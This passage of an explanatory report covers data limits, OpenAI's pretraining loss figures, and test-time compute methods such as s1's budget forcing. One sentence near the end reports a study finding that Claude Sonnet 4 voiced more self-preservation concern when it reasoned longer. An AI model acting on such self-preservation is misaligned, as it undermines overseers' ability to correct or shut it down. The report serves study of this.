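These estimates in years depend heavily on how fast compute grows. If it grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, four epochs would cover 2.9 years and the ceiling about six. The calculation also assumes that developers stay near the Chinchilla ratio. Those who train smaller models on far more text per parameter will run out of text sooner. The calculation ignores the extra compute that ensembles need. It also ignores any overfitting, which would make the four-year ceiling unreachable with ordinary settings.

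Even so, while demand for text keeps doubling, a method that multiplies the supply by a fixed factor only delays a shortage by a fixed number of years. Muennighoff and colleagues hoped their findings would allow further scaling with current data, but concluded that their work "also indicates that there are limits on the scaling horizon". They urged researchers to collect more data and find more effective ways of using what they have.

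### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published unusually direct evidence on whether training has begun to stall. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that AI developers should use the loss of their base models (models that have finished only the main phase of training) as a shared measure of progress. He released OpenAI's figures for held-out code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and newer models have gone below 0.8.

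The loss fell very unevenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer.

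The sharp fall after the three nearly flat years makes a text shortage a much less likely cause of them than it might have seemed in 2025, unless OpenAI found a way around the shortage in early 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a simpler explanation, that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its main training phase, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the flat years are weak evidence about the effect of limited text, and part of the steep fall came from catching up, which OpenAI can't repeat.

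The measurements are also in doubt. The held-out set is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss per token unless the figures are adjusted for it. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

The choice of test text matters more for judging scarcity, because a model can get better at predicting code when its developer adds more code to the training mix, even if the supply of ordinary prose has stopped growing. The figures therefore show that a shortage of text had not stopped OpenAI's base models from improving at code by late 2026. They don't show how much of the training text was new, repeated or synthetic. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as evidence against a plateau but would like to see the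 losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. Separating the effect of text from that of compute would also require the number of unique tokens and epochs behind each point.

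## Test-time compute: the s1 model and budget forcing

If Mowshowitz is right that much of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from models that reason before they answer, developers can improve results without finding more web text, by using more compute each time a user asks a question. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines test-time scaling as adding compute at this stage, in a controllable way, while the model's parameters stay frozen. The model can write one longer reasoning trace or attempt the same question many times. Majority voting means taking the most common answer from many attempts.

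OpenAI made the idea famous in September 2024 with o1-preview. It published charts showing that o1's accuracy on competition mathematics rose with the amount of reasoning, but it kept the method secret and hid the full reasoning traces. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1 with its R1 model, using large-scale reinforcement learning. Muennighoff (2025) and nine co-authors wanted to find the simplest method that gives both strong reasoning and accuracy that rises with test-time compute. They fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further) on just 1,000 worked solutions, then controlled the length of its reasoning from outside the model.

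### Choosing the questions

The team first collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half came from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems from websites. The team also assembled two new sets, one from the probability section of Stanford's PhD qualifying exams in statistics and one of brain-teasers from job interviews at trading firms. They then used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, a reasoning model that showed its traces, to generate a reasoning trace and an answer for each question.

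Three filters cut the pool to 1,000:

- **Quality.** The team dropped questions on which the Gemini service had failed or which had formatting faults, such as references to missing images. This left 51,581.
- **Difficulty.** Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, attempted every question, and the team removed any that either model got right. This left 24,496.
- **Diversity.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the questions by subject. The team repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favoring those with long traces.

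The resulting dataset, s1K, covers 50 subjects. It is mostly mathematics and science, but Willison, in *S1*, also found 15 cryptic crossword clues in it. The team did not require Gemini's answers to be correct, and graded only 53.6% of them as correct.

### Training and the "$50" model

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, on s1K for five epochs. This took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

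The press gave several prices for this run. Willison put it at $6. Muennighoff said about $20, according to SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI’s o1-preview* (2025), and other headlines said "less than $50". Muennighoff told Mauran, in *Researchers created an AI reasoning model on par with OpenAI's o1*, that the cost was an estimate based on running time and the number of chips. The three prices work out to roughly $0.90, $2.90 and $7.20 per chip-hour, so they can all describe the same short run at different rental rates.

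None of these prices covers building a reasoning model from scratch. As Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* points out, s1 built on the training that had gone into Gemini. The prices also leave out the 59,000 Gemini traces and the team's other experiments, one of which took 394 chip-hours. Most importantly, they leave out the training of Qwen2.5 itself. Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations for the 32-billion-parameter version, by the 6ND rule. The seven H100-hours used to fine-tune s1 would come to about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations at full speed, less than a hundred-thousandth as many.

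### How budget forcing works

The fine-tuned model writes a reasoning trace, then a special marker that ends the reasoning, then its answer. Budget forcing controls when that marker appears.

To shorten the reasoning, the program running the model inserts the marker when the trace reaches a token limit, and the model has to answer with what it has worked out so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the program deletes the marker when the model generates it and adds the word "Wait" to the trace, and the model continues from there.

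Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. The model writes that 25 numbers are divisible by 4 and 16 by 6, which makes 41, and generates the end marker. The program replaces the marker with "Wait". A correction often follows that word in ordinary writing, so the model is likely to produce one. It might write that 12 and seven other numbers are divisible by both and have been counted twice, so the answer is 33. The program doesn't check whether 41 is right, and would have inserted "Wait" after a correct answer too.

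Willison notes that the programmer Theia Vogel had described the same trick a few weeks earlier. The s1 team tested it systematically and compared it with other ways of controlling length. When the prompt stated a token limit, the model kept to it in only two of five settings because it couldn't count its tokens reliably. When the team set a number of reasoning steps, the model made the steps longer or shorter to compensate. Budget forcing always kept to the limit. Its best score on AIME24, the 2024 edition of a hard American mathematics competition, was 56.7%, while no other method got above 40%.

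One of these alternatives was to generate traces repeatedly until one was under the limit. With this method, accuracy fell as the limit rose. The team's explanation is that in short traces the model tends to have been on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. This matters for later studies of reasoning length, because a long trace can be a sign that the model made mistakes.

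Others have since extended the method beyond text. *UniT* (2026) applies it to a model that draws and then corrects images. If the model stops early, the program removes the stop signal and adds "Let's edit the image". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), also from the s1 team, presents budget forcing as an early example of moving compute from training to search.

### The scores

The team tested s1 on AIME24, on 500 competition problems called MATH500, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

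| Model | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

The abstract's claim that s1 beats o1-preview "by up to 27%" refers to a relative gain. On AIME24, s1 scored 56.7% and o1-preview scored 44.6%, a difference of 12 percentage points. On the science questions, s1 scored well below o1-preview.

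Most of the improvement over Qwen came from fine-tuning. Budget forcing then raised the AIME24 score from 50% to 57%, but AIME24 has only 30 problems, so this is a rise from 15 correct answers to 17. If adding "Wait" were equally likely to fix an answer or spoil one, two changes would both be fixes a quarter of the time. Budget forcing may help, but this result is very weak evidence that it does. The evidence for choosing "Wait" over "Hmm" is even weaker. When the word was added twice, the model scored 53.3% on AIME24 with "Wait" and 50% with "Hmm", a difference of one problem, and its GPQA Diamond score was the same with either word.

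### What the 1,000 examples taught

The s1 team suggests that Qwen had already been trained on large amounts of reasoning, and that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples activated an existing ability rather than teaching the model to reason. The scores support this, since Qwen could solve 84% of MATH500 before this fine-tuning.

The choice of examples still seems to matter. The team trained comparison models on other selections from the same pool:

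| Training examples | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen for diversity alone | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 with the longest traces | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

All three simpler selections did worse than s1K on both mathematics tests, although the longest traces did best on science. The full pool did about as well as s1K but took 56 times as many chip-hours. The gaps on AIME24 were only four to seven problems, and on MATH500 any 1,000 examples gave most of the gain. The evidence that a small set is enough is therefore stronger than the evidence for this way of choosing it.

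The source of the traces made a large difference on one test. In February 2025 the team released s1.1, which uses the same questions with traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini, according to the team's project page (simplescaling, 2025). According to simplescaling's page for the model, the AIME24 score stayed at 56.7%, and GPQA Diamond rose from 59.6% to 63.6%. On the first of the two 2025 AIME exams, the score rose from 26.7% to 60%, or from four problems to nine out of 15. Students took that exam a few days after the release of s1. The original s1 scored below o1-preview's 37.5% on it, so its lead over o1-preview on the 2024 exam may not reflect a general advantage in mathematics.

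The model's page also lists o1-preview at 40.0% on AIME24 instead of 44.6%, which would make s1's relative gain 42%. On small tests, such percentages are very sensitive to how the other model was run.

In TWIML's podcast interview *Inside s1* (March 2025), Muennighoff discussed how s1 drew on Gemini and R1. He also gave a talk on s1 at Microsoft that spring and later an invited talk, *Test-time scaling* (2025), at a NeurIPS workshop on efficient reasoning.

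### Repeating a small set of traces

The s1 team passed over its 1,000 traces five times. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, went much further. They took models that had finished only their main training and fine-tuned each one with 51,200 updates, one trace per update. The updates could cover 51,200 different traces once, or fewer traces many times. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, in percent:

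| Epochs | Unique traces | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Repetition more than doubled accuracy in every model. The gains stopped roughly when each model had memorized its training traces, which happened sooner in the smallest model. Further repetition made both Qwen models worse.

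Pretraining studies measure something different, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict their finding that a repeated token is at best about as good as a fresh one. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw loss on unseen traces rise while accuracy on the exams improved. The gain in accuracy came partly from the models learning to finish their reasoning, since an attempt without an answer scores nothing. After one epoch they reached an answer before the length limit in only 24% of attempts, compared with 89% after 32 epochs.

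Other experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues fit the idea that fine-tuning on traces mainly teaches a way of working. Training Olmo3-7B on traces that ended in wrong answers worked about as well as training it on traces that ended in right ones, possibly because the wrong ones came from harder problems. That makes it less worrying that 46% of the answers in s1K are wrong. The model that generated the traces still mattered a good deal. The best average accuracy was 35.5% with traces from a Qwen3 model of 8 billion parameters and 21.6% with traces from one of 0.6 billion. Kopiczko and colleagues leave a full explanation of the benefit of repetition as an open problem.

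### Whether longer reasoning keeps helping

The s1 team found that accuracy on AIME24 flattened out by the sixth "Wait", and that suppressing the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once, also limits how long a trace can be.

Parallel attempts are one way around that limit. Majority voting over up to 64 answers from the original Qwen model did not match s1, which the team took as support for longer traces. But s1 had also been fine-tuned, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length. The team also ran parallel methods on s1 itself. One of them, a search called REBASE, uses a second model to score unfinished traces. It improved further than single long traces did, but the scoring requires extra compute.

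A more basic objection is that most of s1's rising curve comes from cutting traces short. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested the two halves of budget forcing separately on AIME24. Lowering the length limit reduced accuracy in all four models tested, including the original Qwen model, which had not been trained on s1K. With a low limit, a model has to answer hard problems before it has finished working on them. Accuracy therefore rises with the limit, but only to the level the model reaches without budget forcing. During DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, by contrast, traces grew longer and the model's best performance rose with them.

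Adding "Wait" had little effect on s1's answers to most problems. Before the fourth addition, the model changed its answers to only two problems. The second "Wait" corrected one of those answers but replaced the other, which had been right, with a wrong one. Accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth. In the divisibility example, a second "Wait" might lead the model to reread "or" as "one but not both" and change the correct 33 to 25. Stopping at the right point would require some way of knowing when an answer is right.

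Wu's averages show slightly more benefit from "Wait" than this suggests. Over repeated runs with "Wait" added twice, three other models gained between 1.7 and 3.3 points and a fourth stayed the same. Wu added "Wait" to those models by prompting them again with the whole conversation, which isn't quite the s1 method. Still, 70% to 99% of answers didn't change after the first "Wait", despite the extra compute.

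### Reasoning length in commercial models

By mid-2025, developers had built length controls into their models. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) could set a maximum number of reasoning tokens for Claude models or turn reasoning off. OpenAI's o-series offered low, medium and high effort, with no way to turn reasoning off. Larger budgets produced longer traces, but the link was modest, whereas budget forcing imposes an exact limit. Some developers train separate modes instead. LG's EXAONE-4.0, for example, has one mode for chat and another for explicit reasoning (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026).

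Gema and colleagues used these controls to look for tasks where longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one task, models had to count the fruits in a prompt that mentioned an apple and an orange alongside irrelevant mathematical statements. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. When the prompt contained irrelevant Python code instead, Claude's accuracy fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning.

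The most dramatic result is harder to interpret. When the prompt contained five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest traces to 30% on its longest. The researchers had let the model choose its own length, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Some attempts may therefore have run longer because they had already gone wrong, as the s1 team had suspected of its own long traces. R1 showed no such fall when the researchers set the budget. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both settings, so its results are better evidence that length itself can hurt.

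Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and on standard arithmetic tests the models stayed accurate with long reasoning. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern about self-preservation when it reasoned for longer, so a safety test run with short reasoning traces may miss behavior that appears in long ones.

Extra reasoning is also limited on factual questions, since it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports tests on 1,000 short factual questions. Of the models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Flash became consistently more accurate with more reasoning, but it also gave more made-up answers, as did GPT-5-mini.
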